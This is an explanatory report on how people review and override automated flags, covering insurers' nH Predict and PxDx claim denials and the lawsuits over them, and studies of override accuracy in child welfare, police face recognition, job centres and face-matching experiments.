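Brianna Lennon, the Missouri clerk, could answer a citizenship flag with one form from her own files. A health insurance reviewer works for the company that pays for the care and rarely has a document that decisive. The reviewer usually has to judge how much care a patient still needs, and two doctors can read the same notes differently.

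Reporters and lawyers have examined two American systems most closely. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home, and PxDx checks whether the diagnosis on a bill justifies the test. Most of what outsiders know about how staff used them comes from leaked documents and from lawsuits that have not reached trial.

### How nH Predict influences the date of a review

Medicare is the US public health insurance for older people, and private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, owns naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave hospital. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated naviHealth's prediction tool, nH Predict, in a 2023 series reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They report that the tool uses details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living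 situation and physical function to find similar people among six million past patients. It then produces a six-page report with an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date.

If insurers had stopped paying too early for many of those past patients, the estimate would be too short. When Ross and Herman wrote, naviHealth had published no study of the tool's accuracy.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how the company's staff use the nH Predict report. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the prediction to help choose a date for reviewing whether the patient still qualifies. The coordinator then collects the nursing home's records and either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director. Only the medical director, who is a doctor, can deny coverage.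 According to UnitedHealth, these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

Even on this account, the prediction can affect who loses coverage, because it influences how soon reviews start. Suppose each review wrongly ends one in 20 of the stays that should continue. A patient who needs 40 days and has reviews on days 14, 21, 28 and 35 has about a 19% chance of losing coverage too early. If the reviews start on day 28, the chance is about 10%. UnitedHealth points out that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway, but a prediction can make them happen earlier.

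### When the nursing notes contradicted the date

In 2019, the nH Predict model estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, could leave a Wisconsin nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes showed that she was in extreme pain and could not dress herself, use the toilet or push a walker without help.

Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria, according to records that Ross and Herman obtained. The records are direct evidence that a doctor used the prediction to support a denial, but weaker evidence about UnitedHealth, which neither insured Walter nor owned naviHealth at the time. More than a year after the denial, a judge called her insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that it owed her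 for more than three weeks of treatment.

UnitedHealth insured Dolores Millam, who entered a nursing home on 3 August 2020 after surgery on a broken leg. Her doctor had told her to keep off the leg for at least six weeks, but the nH Predict model estimated a stay of 15 days. A couple of days after the 15 days were up, UnitedHealth told her it would stop paying, although staff were still moving her with a mechanical lift. She lost her first two appeals, stayed until late October and ran up a bill of almost $40,000 before a judge ordered the insurer to pay in full.

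Millam's notes were strong evidence that she could not live alone, but Medicare covers a nursing home stay only if the patient needs skilled nursing or therapy every day and cannot practically get it elsewhere. A patient who cannot walk may mainly need help with washing and dressing, which is not enough to qualify. Livanta, the outside body that heard one of Millam's early appeals, found no medical need for daily skilled nursing. The judge disagreed and found that she was still a safety risk.

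A reviewer therefore has to check the notes for the treatment a patient is receiving, as well as for what the patient cannot do. The notes are not neutral either, because nursing homes have made money by keeping patients as long as Medicare would pay.

Some cases were less open to dispute. STAT (2023) reported that naviHealth employees complained in 2021 that people higher up were blocking their attempts to go beyond the algorithm's date. Several of the patients needed daily infusions to treat infections. Medicare's rules count intravenous injections as skilled nursing, so the notes about these infusions were directly relevant to whether the patients qualified for coverage. By their account, the employees noticed the contradiction and tried to override the prediction, but lacked the authority.

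### How closely did staff have to follow the prediction?

Ars Technica, citing documents obtained by STAT, reports that naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing home stays within 3% of their predicted length, and narrowed the margin to 1% in 2023. Case managers who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, told STAT that the company fired her for missing it and for falling behind on her paperwork.

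The Online Journalism Awards entry for STAT's series, *Denied by AI*, calls the one percent margin an "overall target", which suggests an average across many patients. For a single patient, one percent of 16.6 days would be an absurd margin of four hours. If a case manager had 20 patients with predicted stays of 15 days each, the total would be 300 days and the margin three days. If one patient stayed ten days too long, the other stays would have to total at least seven days less than predicted, so a patient's coverage could depend on how quickly the case manager's other patients recovered.

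The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed on behalf of patients and their families, repeats the 1% figure. UnitedHealth Group's *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025) denies the whole paragraph about targets and discipline, without explaining whether the company disputes the number, the punishments or both. The evidence for the targets is still mainly leaked documents and employees' accounts.

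### How Cigna's doctors signed off denials

Cigna, another large insurer, used a much simpler system than nH Predict, called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". A doctor's bill carries one code for the test or procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna decided in advance which diagnoses justified each test or procedure. When the two codes on a bill did not match, PxDx marked the claim for denial and put it in a batch for one of Cigna's doctors to sign.

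ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023, from internal company records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a Cigna doctor's signature added almost no evidence beyond the mismatch itself. The mismatch might be a good reason not to pay, for instance if the test was useless for that condition. But the doctor who ordered the test might have explained the reason in the notes and left it out of the code. Like the motor insurance database in Pryor's case, Cigna's list could be accurate and still miss the fact that mattered. Cigna's doctors deferred to the flag in an unusual way, by not opening the document that might have contradicted it.

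Cigna replied that PxDx checked the codes for common, low-cost procedures and helped it pay doctors faster. It added that the check did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment, and that a doctor who had used the wrong code could resubmit the bill. These are reasonable points about delay, but a patient could still owe money for a test the insurer should have covered. Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) reports that, in a second lawsuit, Cigna called the news report behind the allegations "misleading".

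At ten minutes each, reading all 300,000 files would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna could have done less work by asking the ordering doctor for the missing reason before refusing to pay.

### What have the lawsuits revealed?

Suzanne Kisting-Leung, whose name is on the California case against Cigna, can no longer sue over PxDx. The judge accepted evidence from Cigna doctor Julie Kessel and found that Kisting-Leung and two other patients lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients evidently struggle to tell which process an insurer used to reject their claims.

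Two other patients are continuing the case. Lawyers for both sides reported in their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that by late August Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and several of its witnesses had testified. They proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the patients to ask to represent a wider class. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

The UnitedHealth case is named after Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91, according to Healthcare Dive. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home after about 19 days. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. The surviving claims allege that UnitedHealth broke a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

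A verdict for the patients would therefore not establish that Lokken needed a longer stay. The patients' lawyers explain in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that one of their proposed measures of damages is the extra premium members paid for a review they did not get.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth also had to produce records of how care coordinators were paid, evaluated and disciplined, which could settle the dispute about the 1% target. The magistrate judge did not require the tool's source code or underlying data, so the patients' experts may struggle to test its accuracy. UnitedHealth had until 29 April to produce the documents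 (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*).

These documents go to the patients' lawyers, not to the public. So far, outsiders can learn more from UnitedHealth's court filing, which confirms that coordinators use nH Predict when setting review dates. The company also stated that since May 2023 coordinators had not used the tool in any part of *prior authorisation*, the insurer's approval of care before it starts. That wording suggests that they did so earlier. The filing puts naviHealth's current staff at about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, but gives no figure for how long a doctor spends on each case.

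*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026) lists ten stays in nursing homes or similar facilities for which UnitedHealth stopped paying after about eight to 19 days. Those lengths do not show that reviewers followed the tool. To show that, the patients' lawyers would need to compare each denial with the date the tool predicted, then check whether the patient's notes supported a longer stay. Under *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), they have until 31 December 2026 to seek class status, and the case should be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027.

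### What do successful appeals prove?

The complaint against UnitedHealth attributes a 90% error rate to nH Predict. The lawyers inferred this from their belief that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time, which UnitedHealth denies. Even if they are right about the appeals, that would not mean 90% of all denials were wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. It also would not show how far the predicted dates were from the right ones.

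KFF, a health policy research group, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers together refused about 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in full or in part in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 81.7% of those wholly or partly. About 10% of all refusals were therefore reversed, about 2% were upheld on appeal, and the other 88% were not appealed. If a reversal always meant a mistake, the share of refusals that were mistakes could be anywhere from about 10% to 98%.

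A reversal doesn't always mean the first reviewer was wrong on the evidence available. The doctor's office may have left out a scan or a note and sent it only with the appeal. Conversely, a patient who is dying or short of money may never challenge a bad decision.

The federal health department's inspector general avoided the selection problem by randomly sampling 250 prior authorisation refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. In a 2022 report, the inspector general found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. This is much better evidence about ordinary refusals than the 80% reversal rate. It is not an error rate for nH Predict, because the sample covered many kinds of care and UnitedHealth did not start using the tool until July 2019.

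The complaint also claims that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but its footnote cites a KFF study of a different market, the individual insurance plans created by the Affordable Care Act. KFF's Medicare Advantage figure for prior authorisation is more than 50 times higher, though still low. The lawyers also allege that after a successful appeal, UnitedHealth immediately asks for new records and starts the process again, which the company denies.

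UnitedHealth's denial rate is another indirect measure. A Senate investigation found that the company refused 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, by which time it had begun using naviHealth. The rise is a good reason to investigate, but stricter human reviewers could have produced much of it. The Senate's figures cover requests to start care, whereas the predicted discharge date matters mainly once a patient is in a nursing home. The figures also include rehabilitation hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict.

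### Who must read the file?

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about whether care is necessary on the patient's circumstances, including their medical history, their doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare explained that insurers may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end care based on that prediction alone. They must first reassess the patient's condition.

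The procedure UnitedHealth describes would comply with the rule if its doctors do decide from the notes. An insurer that ended a patient's coverage only because day 17 had arrived would break it. The rule is harder to apply when a doctor cites both the prediction and a selective reading of the notes, because the prediction is then not the only reason.

In early November 2023, shortly before the rule took effect, UnitedHealth managers told frontline reviewers to use more discretion and to stop following a set of rules that limited access to rehabilitation, according to an employee and internal documents cited by STAT (2023). Congress and Medicare officials were also paying closer attention to insurers' denials at the time.

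California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar principles to health insurers that the state regulates. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not software, may deny care as medically unnecessary. Any tool the insurer uses must draw on the patient's own clinical history, not only on group data.

A signature requirement alone would not have stopped PxDx, because Cigna's doctors signed the denials. The duty to consider the patient's circumstances is more demanding, but the law sets no minimum time for reading a file. The law is also unlikely to help Medicare Advantage patients, since federal law overrides most state regulation of their plans.

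In January 2026 the federal government began a six-year pilot that brings AI-assisted prior authorisation to traditional Medicare, which had rarely required advance approval. The pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), operates in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers a short list of services that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and some knee surgery.

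Technology companies screen the requests, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. The provider can resubmit a refused request with more evidence as often as it likes. The companies earn a share, adjusted for quality, of the spending they prevent, so they have a financial reason to refuse. But traditional Medicare pays for each service, which gives providers a reason to request too many services.

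A company could save money by stopping useless operations or by wearing doctors down until they gave up on useful ones, so lower spending in the six states would not by itself show that the pilot works. Independent doctors could tell which had happened by reviewing a random sample of refused requests, including those that nobody appealed.

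## How often do officials override a system, and how often are they right?

How often officials override a system does not show how often their decisions are right. A clerk who accepts 99 out of 100 flags may be deferring to the system, or those 99 flags may be correct. Telling the difference requires knowing which flags were wrong.

### Two rates worth measuring

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong flags that officials override, and the *wrongful override rate* is the share of correct flags that they override. If officials overrode flags at random, the two rates would be equal, so the gap between them shows how well officials tell wrong flags from correct ones.

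In an invented example, two benefits offices each receive 1,000 flags, of which 50 are wrong. Staff in Office A override 60 flags, 30 of which are wrong. Staff in Office B override five flags, all of which are wrong.

| | Following every flag | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags overridden | 0 | 60 | 5 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 60% (30 of 50) | 10% (5 of 50) |
| Wrongful override rate | 0% | 3.2% (30 of 950) | 0% |
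| Wrong flags followed | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| Correct flags overridden | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total mistakes | 50 | 50 | 45 |

Office A makes as many mistakes as staff who never override a flag, and more than Office B, but it may still be the better office. It protects 25 more people from wrong flags than Office B does, and overrides 30 more correct ones. If cutting off an entitled claimant does more than 1.2 times as much harm as paying someone who isn't entitled, Office A does less harm overall than Office B.

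The result also depends on how good the system is, because staff who improve on a poor system's results could make a good system's results worse. If only five of the 1,000 flags were wrong, staff who overrode wrong and correct flags at Office A's rates would override three of the wrong flags and about 31 of the correct ones.

Offices seldom know how often officials override a system or how often they are right to do so, and some of the best evidence arose by accident. These rates are hard to measure because an override often ends the inquiry that would have shown whether it was right. For example, the police don't check the identity of a passer-by they decide not to stop, and nobody visits a family after a call worker closes its case.

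### When a fault produced the wrong scores

Workers who answer the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scored most cases from 1 to 20, using records of a family's past contact with public services and the courts. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the program labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker could still decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

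A fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so the program calculated some scores from bad information. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. They studied 11,802 referrals, excluding cases in which the workers had no choice.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those that should not have had the label. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels. If no more than 30% of the labels were wrong, they would also have overridden between 30% and 34% of the correct ones. Workers could tell wrong labels from correct ones only modestly well.

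"Wrong" here means the label did not match the properly calculated score. A worker who closed a correctly labelled case had not necessarily made a mistake, because the score was only one consideration. For example, the caller might have described something trivial, or the county might have looked into the family recently.

The workers did much better when the score was too low than when it was too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. When a case should have had the mandatory label, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. Their decisions showed little sign that they noticed when scores were too high, except at the top of the scale. The study is therefore stronger evidence that officials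 can spot a danger the system has missed than that they can clear someone it has wrongly flagged.

The results of social workers' visits suggest that the workers' judgement was sound. Among investigated families in the 11-to-15 range, more than half of those with too low a score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. These figures cover only the families whom social workers visited, so they can't show how many of the closed cases needed help.

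De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers could open the records, which still showed the correct information. The workers had also learned the job before the program arrived, and people hired later might be worse at checking. It is less clear whether displaying only a number helped. A list of the facts behind the score might have exposed the fault, or it might have led workers not to open the records.

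An official can catch a wrong input by comparing it with the correct one, as the officers in San Francisco could have done with the misread number plate. If a program has the right facts but gives them the wrong weight, checking them against the file won't reveal the error. The county has since fixed the fault, so these figures describe its staff and software in 2016 and 2017.

In a similar accident in Maryland, people miscalculated the sentences recommended to judges. According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, the judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. Officials may therefore catch errors in one direction more often than errors in the other.

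### London's camera operators in 2018 and 2019

Fussey and Murray observed six of the London Metropolitan Police's test deployments of live face recognition between June 2018 and February 2019 (*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, 2019). When the system flagged a match, operators in a control room compared the two pictures and decided whether the match was credible. If they accepted it, officers on the street tried to stop the person and check their identity.

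Police rejected 16 of the 42 alerts the researchers analysed and acted on the other 26. Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the remaining 22. The system had correctly matched eight of the people stopped to the watchlist and misidentified the other 14.

Nobody checked the identities of the people in the 16 rejected alerts, so the share of wrong alerts that police caught is uncertain. If every rejection was right, police caught 16 of 30 wrong alerts, or 53%, excluding the alerts for the four people lost in the crowd. If some of the rejected alerts were correct, the share was lower.

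Some rejections were clearly right, because the software had matched a man with a woman, but others may have been wrong. At the last deployment, in Romford, street officers received alerts on handheld devices at the same time as the control room, and stopped four people whose alerts the control room rejected. These four are among the 26, because officers acted on the alerts. Three were the wrong person, including a 14-year-old schoolboy, but the fourth was wanted and the officers made an arrest. Four cases are too few to give an error rate, but they show that operators can reject a correct match.

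The police acted on all of the first seven alerts, and six of those were wrong. Of the next 35, they rejected 16 and stopped the wrong person eight times, so they may have caught as many as 67% of the wrong alerts after the first seven. Fussey and Murray noticed the operators becoming more confident in their judgement. But the locations, watchlists and equipment also changed between deployments, so experience may not explain all of the improvement.

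A stricter threshold might have stopped more wrong alerts than the operators did. The system alerted at a similarity score of 0.55. The observers list the scores for the four deployments in Soho and Romford, where officers stopped nine people by mistake. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine stops and 15 of the 16 rejected alerts without anyone having to judge a face in a few seconds, but it would also have lost two of the eight correct alerts. Because 0.61 is chosen with hindsight, it would probably do less well on new alerts.

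After stopping someone, officers usually asked for an ordinary identity document and used a fingerprint scanner if the person did not offer one. These checks showed that the 14 alerts were wrong. In Reno, by contrast, Jager had a valid licence to go on but did not treat it as conclusive. Even when officers discover the error in the street, they have already stopped someone. In the schoolboy's case, five plain-clothes officers had surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street.

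The London figures are now out of date because the force has since raised its threshold for an alert. In 2024–25, only ten of its 2,077 alerts were false. Officers did not stop four of those ten people, so they caught at most 40% of the false alerts before a stop. If they had wrongly rejected 1% of the correct alerts, they would have missed about 21 people on the watchlist, compared with ten false alerts in total.

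### How well can anyone check a face?

The London operators' task is difficult even for people who do it every day. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested staff at the Australian Passport Office, who use face searches to find applicants who already hold a passport in another name. The software picked the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million, and the staff had 18 seconds to decide whether the applicant was among them. The applicant appeared in half of the lists.

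The 24 review staff, who check such lists as part of their daily work, were right 48.1% of the time. A comparison group of 48 students and members of the public scored 47.6%. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% but caught no fraudsters. Seven specialist examiners scored 69.1%.

Staff who had worked at the office longer were no more accurate. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so an office could gain more by choosing people who are good at the task than by relying on long service. The specialists were more accurate because they picked the wrong face less often. They were about as likely as everyone else to say that the applicant was absent when the applicant was there. Their advantage might have come from training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability, but a test of seven people cannot separate these.

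The lists were difficult partly because the software had filled them with lookalikes and the two pictures of an adult applicant were taken almost ten years apart on average. But in an earlier experiment that White and colleagues describe, people made mistakes 30% of the time even when matching good-quality photographs taken only minutes apart.

Software has improved greatly since 2015, so the scores do not measure how well a modern system and its operator work together, although the human part of the task has changed less.

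Staff may miss even more mismatches at work than they did in the test. One estimate put fraud at about one passport application in 400, and laboratory work suggests that people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into the lists that staff check at work. A police force could similarly send its operators some alerts it knows are false, and measure how many they catch without stopping anybody.

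A review that consists only of comparing two faces is likely to have a low catch rate unless the reviewers have a proven talent for it.

### Where staff almost never override

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three groups with a program that used 24 pieces of information about each person. A person's group determined what help they could apply for. About 30% of people were placed in the third group, which in practice received little help. Clerks could reject the program's choice, but early statistics indicated that they did so in just under one case in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

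We don't know how many people the program put in the wrong group. If it misplaced one in ten, clerks who overrode 1% of its choices caught at most a tenth of its mistakes, and fewer if some of their overrides were wrong.

The official count probably understates the clerks' influence. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the program but reluctant to override it, and sometimes worked around it instead of openly correcting it. They could do this in the interview, when an unemployed person described their main obstacle to finding work and the clerk had to choose one of 22 set answers. A different answer could put the person in a different group with no override on record. AlgorithmWatch also reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to suit what the person expected.

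Clerks agree with 99% of the program's results, but some have changed the answers to get the result they wanted. This makes the program look more accurate to its designers than it is. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Court ruled against it.

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack a woman again after she has reported him. Officials told The New York Times in 2024 that officers accepted its result about 95% of the time. If a fifth of the results were wrong, officers who overrode 5% could correct at most a quarter of the mistakes. The overall override rate does not measure how often officers correct the most dangerous mistake, a score that is too low, which can leave a woman without protection.

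### When overriding makes decisions worse

Child welfare staff in Douglas County, Colorado, had the opposite habit. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed recordings of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of possible maltreatment. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Those teams discussed each report before looking at the score.

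The researchers found no significant link between scores and decisions, and only two cases in which a score changed the decision, both from closing the case to pursuing it. Staff usually explained away scores that surprised them. One team closed a case with a score of 19, near the top of the scale, because the concerns behind it "are from the past" and the agency had already investigated them.

That was a reasonable argument, since the program used only historical records, not the new report. Even a score of 20 meant only a 35% predicted chance of removal. But Eiermann and colleagues never saw staff question a score that matched their own judgment. Officials who examine only the scores they disagree with will miss every case in which they and the program make the same mistake. The recordings can't show whether the decisions were good, and the county has since changed the program.

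Research on judges gives a better idea of the harm that overrides can do. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a study in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. In another study, some of the 62 judges made better decisions than they would have by following the algorithm. The review suggests that these judges may be better at picking out what matters from information the algorithm lacks. The result implies that the other judges would have done at least as well by following the algorithm's recommendations.

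Overrides can also be unfair. The review summarises work by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), who found that a defendant's race, age, job and marital status helped predict when judges would depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice, and that Black defendants received longer sentences. A study of bail decisions in Kentucky, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. *Better Together?* (2025), a field trial in child protection, cites the Kentucky study and three others as evidence of a pattern of poor overrides.

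A higher override rate is therefore not a sign of better oversight, and officials may override the wrong cases. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites evidence that people rely on an algorithm too much when their own knowledge is more valuable and too little when it is less valuable. An experiment by Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that people were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate.

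The call workers in Allegheny County had correct records that the program had failed to read, and the better judges may also have used facts the algorithm lacked. An official who has seen a confirmed licence or a nurse's note often has information the system lacks too, but one who overrides a flag because the person seems honest usually doesn't.

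## Why do people accept a flag that is wrong?

People might accept a wrong flag because they stop looking carefully once a system has given an answer, or because they look just as carefully but demand less proof. They might also trust a system that has usually been right, or already believe the same thing. Experiments can help tell these explanations apart because researchers know which flags are wrong and can change one thing at a time.

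### Less attention or less proof?

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed 30 students 210 pairs of faces and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. Every pair had a label, like the result an officer sees when supervising an airport passport gate. The labels were correct for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for 20%. The researchers warned the students that some labels were wrong and told them to ignore all the labels.

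Students who were told to ignore the labels on pairs of photographs were still influenced by them. When both photographs showed the same person, the students were right 81% of the time with a correct label and 72% with a wrong one. When the photographs showed different people, the figures were 69% and 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers asked another 30 students to check each pair carefully instead of ignoring the labels. Their accuracy on different people fell from 70% with a correct label to 48% with a wrong one. The groups were too small to establish that the second instruction was worse than the first. But the instruction to check carefully, which is close to what agencies ask of officials who review flags, clearly did not protect the students from wrong labels.

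One possible reason is that labels draw attention away from the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this with 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. They excluded 33 who made mistakes with pairs of celebrities. The others rated 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale, from certain the faces belonged to different people to certain they belonged to the same person. One group saw no labels. The rest saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, a label the researchers attributed to either a computer or another person.

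Howard and colleagues analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before they say "same". Suppose the viewer's impression of how similar two faces are can be written as a number. It averages 0 for pairs of different people and 1.4 for pairs of the same person, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The two ranges overlap, so some pairs of lookalikes seem more alike than some pairs of pictures of one person. The viewer answers "same" whenever the number is above a cutoff, called the *criterion*. The distance of 1.4 between the averages is the viewer's *sensitivity*.

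Like a system's threshold, the cutoff reduces one kind of mistake by allowing more of the other. The cutoffs in this table are chosen to come close to the volunteers' real answers in the last two columns.

| Label | Cutoff in the example | Same person, accepted | Different people, accepted | Same person, accepted by volunteers | Different people, accepted by volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
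| "Different people" | 0.95 | 67% | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| None | 0.85 | 71% | 20% | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 0.70 | 76% | 24% | 72% | 25% |

If labels had distracted the volunteers, the two averages would have moved closer together. With a distance of 1.0 and the cutoff still at 0.85, a viewer would recognise only 56% of true pairs and still wrongly accept 20% of the others. The volunteers' sensitivity, which measures this distance, was 1.39 without labels, 1.38 with "different" labels and 1.24 with "same" labels. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, though a slight loss of attention is possible. The cutoff changed more clearly and was lower for pairs labelled "same" than for pairs labelled "different".

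A wrong "same" label modestly increased how often volunteers mistook two different people for one person, from 19% to 25%. They still rejected the label three-quarters of the time.

Lowering the criterion is also reasonable when a label is usually right, because people then need less evidence from the faces to agree with it. In this experiment, each pair had the right label for half the volunteers and the wrong one for the other half, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched. But the researchers had not told the volunteers how accurate the labels were.

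If officials accept wrong matches for this reason, telling them to look harder will not help much. In Reno, Jager did look at the photographs and found them strikingly similar. He might have dismissed the resemblance if the casino's software had not already flagged Killinger, although we cannot confirm that from one arrest.

Labels from a person also swayed volunteers as much as labels from a computer, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than distrusted computers' ability (8%). Volunteers seem to have been influenced by being given an answer first, regardless of its source. A guard who says "that's him" could sway a police officer as much as the software does.

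### How a good record makes errors harder to catch

In Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment, another 30 students saw no wrong labels in the first 140 pairs, and they learned after each of the first 70 answers whether they were right. Some of the last 70 pairs had wrong labels. Accuracy was lower with a wrong label than with a correct one, by 39 percentage points on pairs of different people and 25 points on pairs of the same person.

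The 39-point gap is a rough figure, because each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people in that final block. But across all wrongly labelled pairs, these students did clearly worse than those in the first experiment. After more than a hundred correct labels, they had good reason to trust the next one. Police officers whose cameras are right 99% of the time are in a similar position.

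People can trust a system too much, but they also reject its correct answers. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five online experiments with 608 people in the final samples. Participants judged whether the faces in 84 pairs matched, then judged another 84 pairs either without help again or with answers from a simulated system. In the first experiment, the system was right about 82 of the 84 pairs, and participants were told how accurate it was. Its answers raised their average accuracy from 75% to 83%, but they would have scored 98% by copying all of them.

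At 83% accuracy, the average participant made about 14 mistakes. The system made two, so at least 12 of the participant's mistakes came from overriding a correct answer. The system's wrong answers still did harm, because participants were less accurate on those pairs than people had been without help.

These participants would have been right more often if they had always accepted the system's answer. Someone who is right 75% of the time alone has odds of 3 to 1 of being right, and the system's odds were 41 to 1. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, the system is about 14 times as likely to be right when they disagree. A person who accepts one of its rare errors may be following a sensible policy. To do better than the system, they need to know which of its answers to doubt, and they can seldom tell by looking at the same two faces again.

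Carragher and Hancock expected people to outperform a system whose mistakes were obvious. In their last experiment, one version of the system was wrong only about eight pairs that at least 89% of earlier participants had judged correctly without help. People working with it still scored only 83%, while the system alone scored 90.5%. The system's wrong answers lowered people's accuracy even on these easy pairs, and lowered it more on hard pairs, where people were presumably less confident in their own judgment.

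Participants did not follow every system. One that was right only 55% of the time did not change their accuracy, even when the researchers had told them only that it would be right about "most" pairs. They had apparently noticed that it was unreliable.

In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) asked 160 Americans whether they trusted such a system, then had them use it. The system judged 38 of 40 pairs correctly. Accuracy rose by a median of 10 percentage points among the 130 people who trusted it and by about six among the other 30. But those who trusted it corrected only 53% of its errors, while the others corrected 67%. Without the system's answers, both groups had judged about 78% of such pairs correctly. The comparison of errors is tentative because each person saw only two errors and few people distrusted the system.

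Fifteen participants judged all 40 pairs correctly with the system's help, so they corrected both of its errors and accepted its other answers. High scorers tended to trust the system and to be good at matching faces without it. This makes sense because a skilled person who distrusts the system rejects correct answers, and a person who trusts it needs skill to notice its errors.

### When the flag agrees with what people already think

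Police officers have their own theories about how offenders behave. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch officers up to three invented cases. In each, the officers had to choose between two places to intercept a fleeing suspect, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. In a case about a cash machine robbery, one place was near the motorway. Officers the researchers had consulted beforehand said that such robbers nearly always escape by motorway.

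Officers rated their trust in a recommendation at about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7 when it fitted this kind of professional judgement. When it did not, they rated their trust at 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one, but explanations made no statistically significant difference overall. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought. However, officers rated recommendations that went against their judgement less than half a point lower, which was still above the middle of the scale. Preferring the motorway may also have been correct, since the cases had no right answer.

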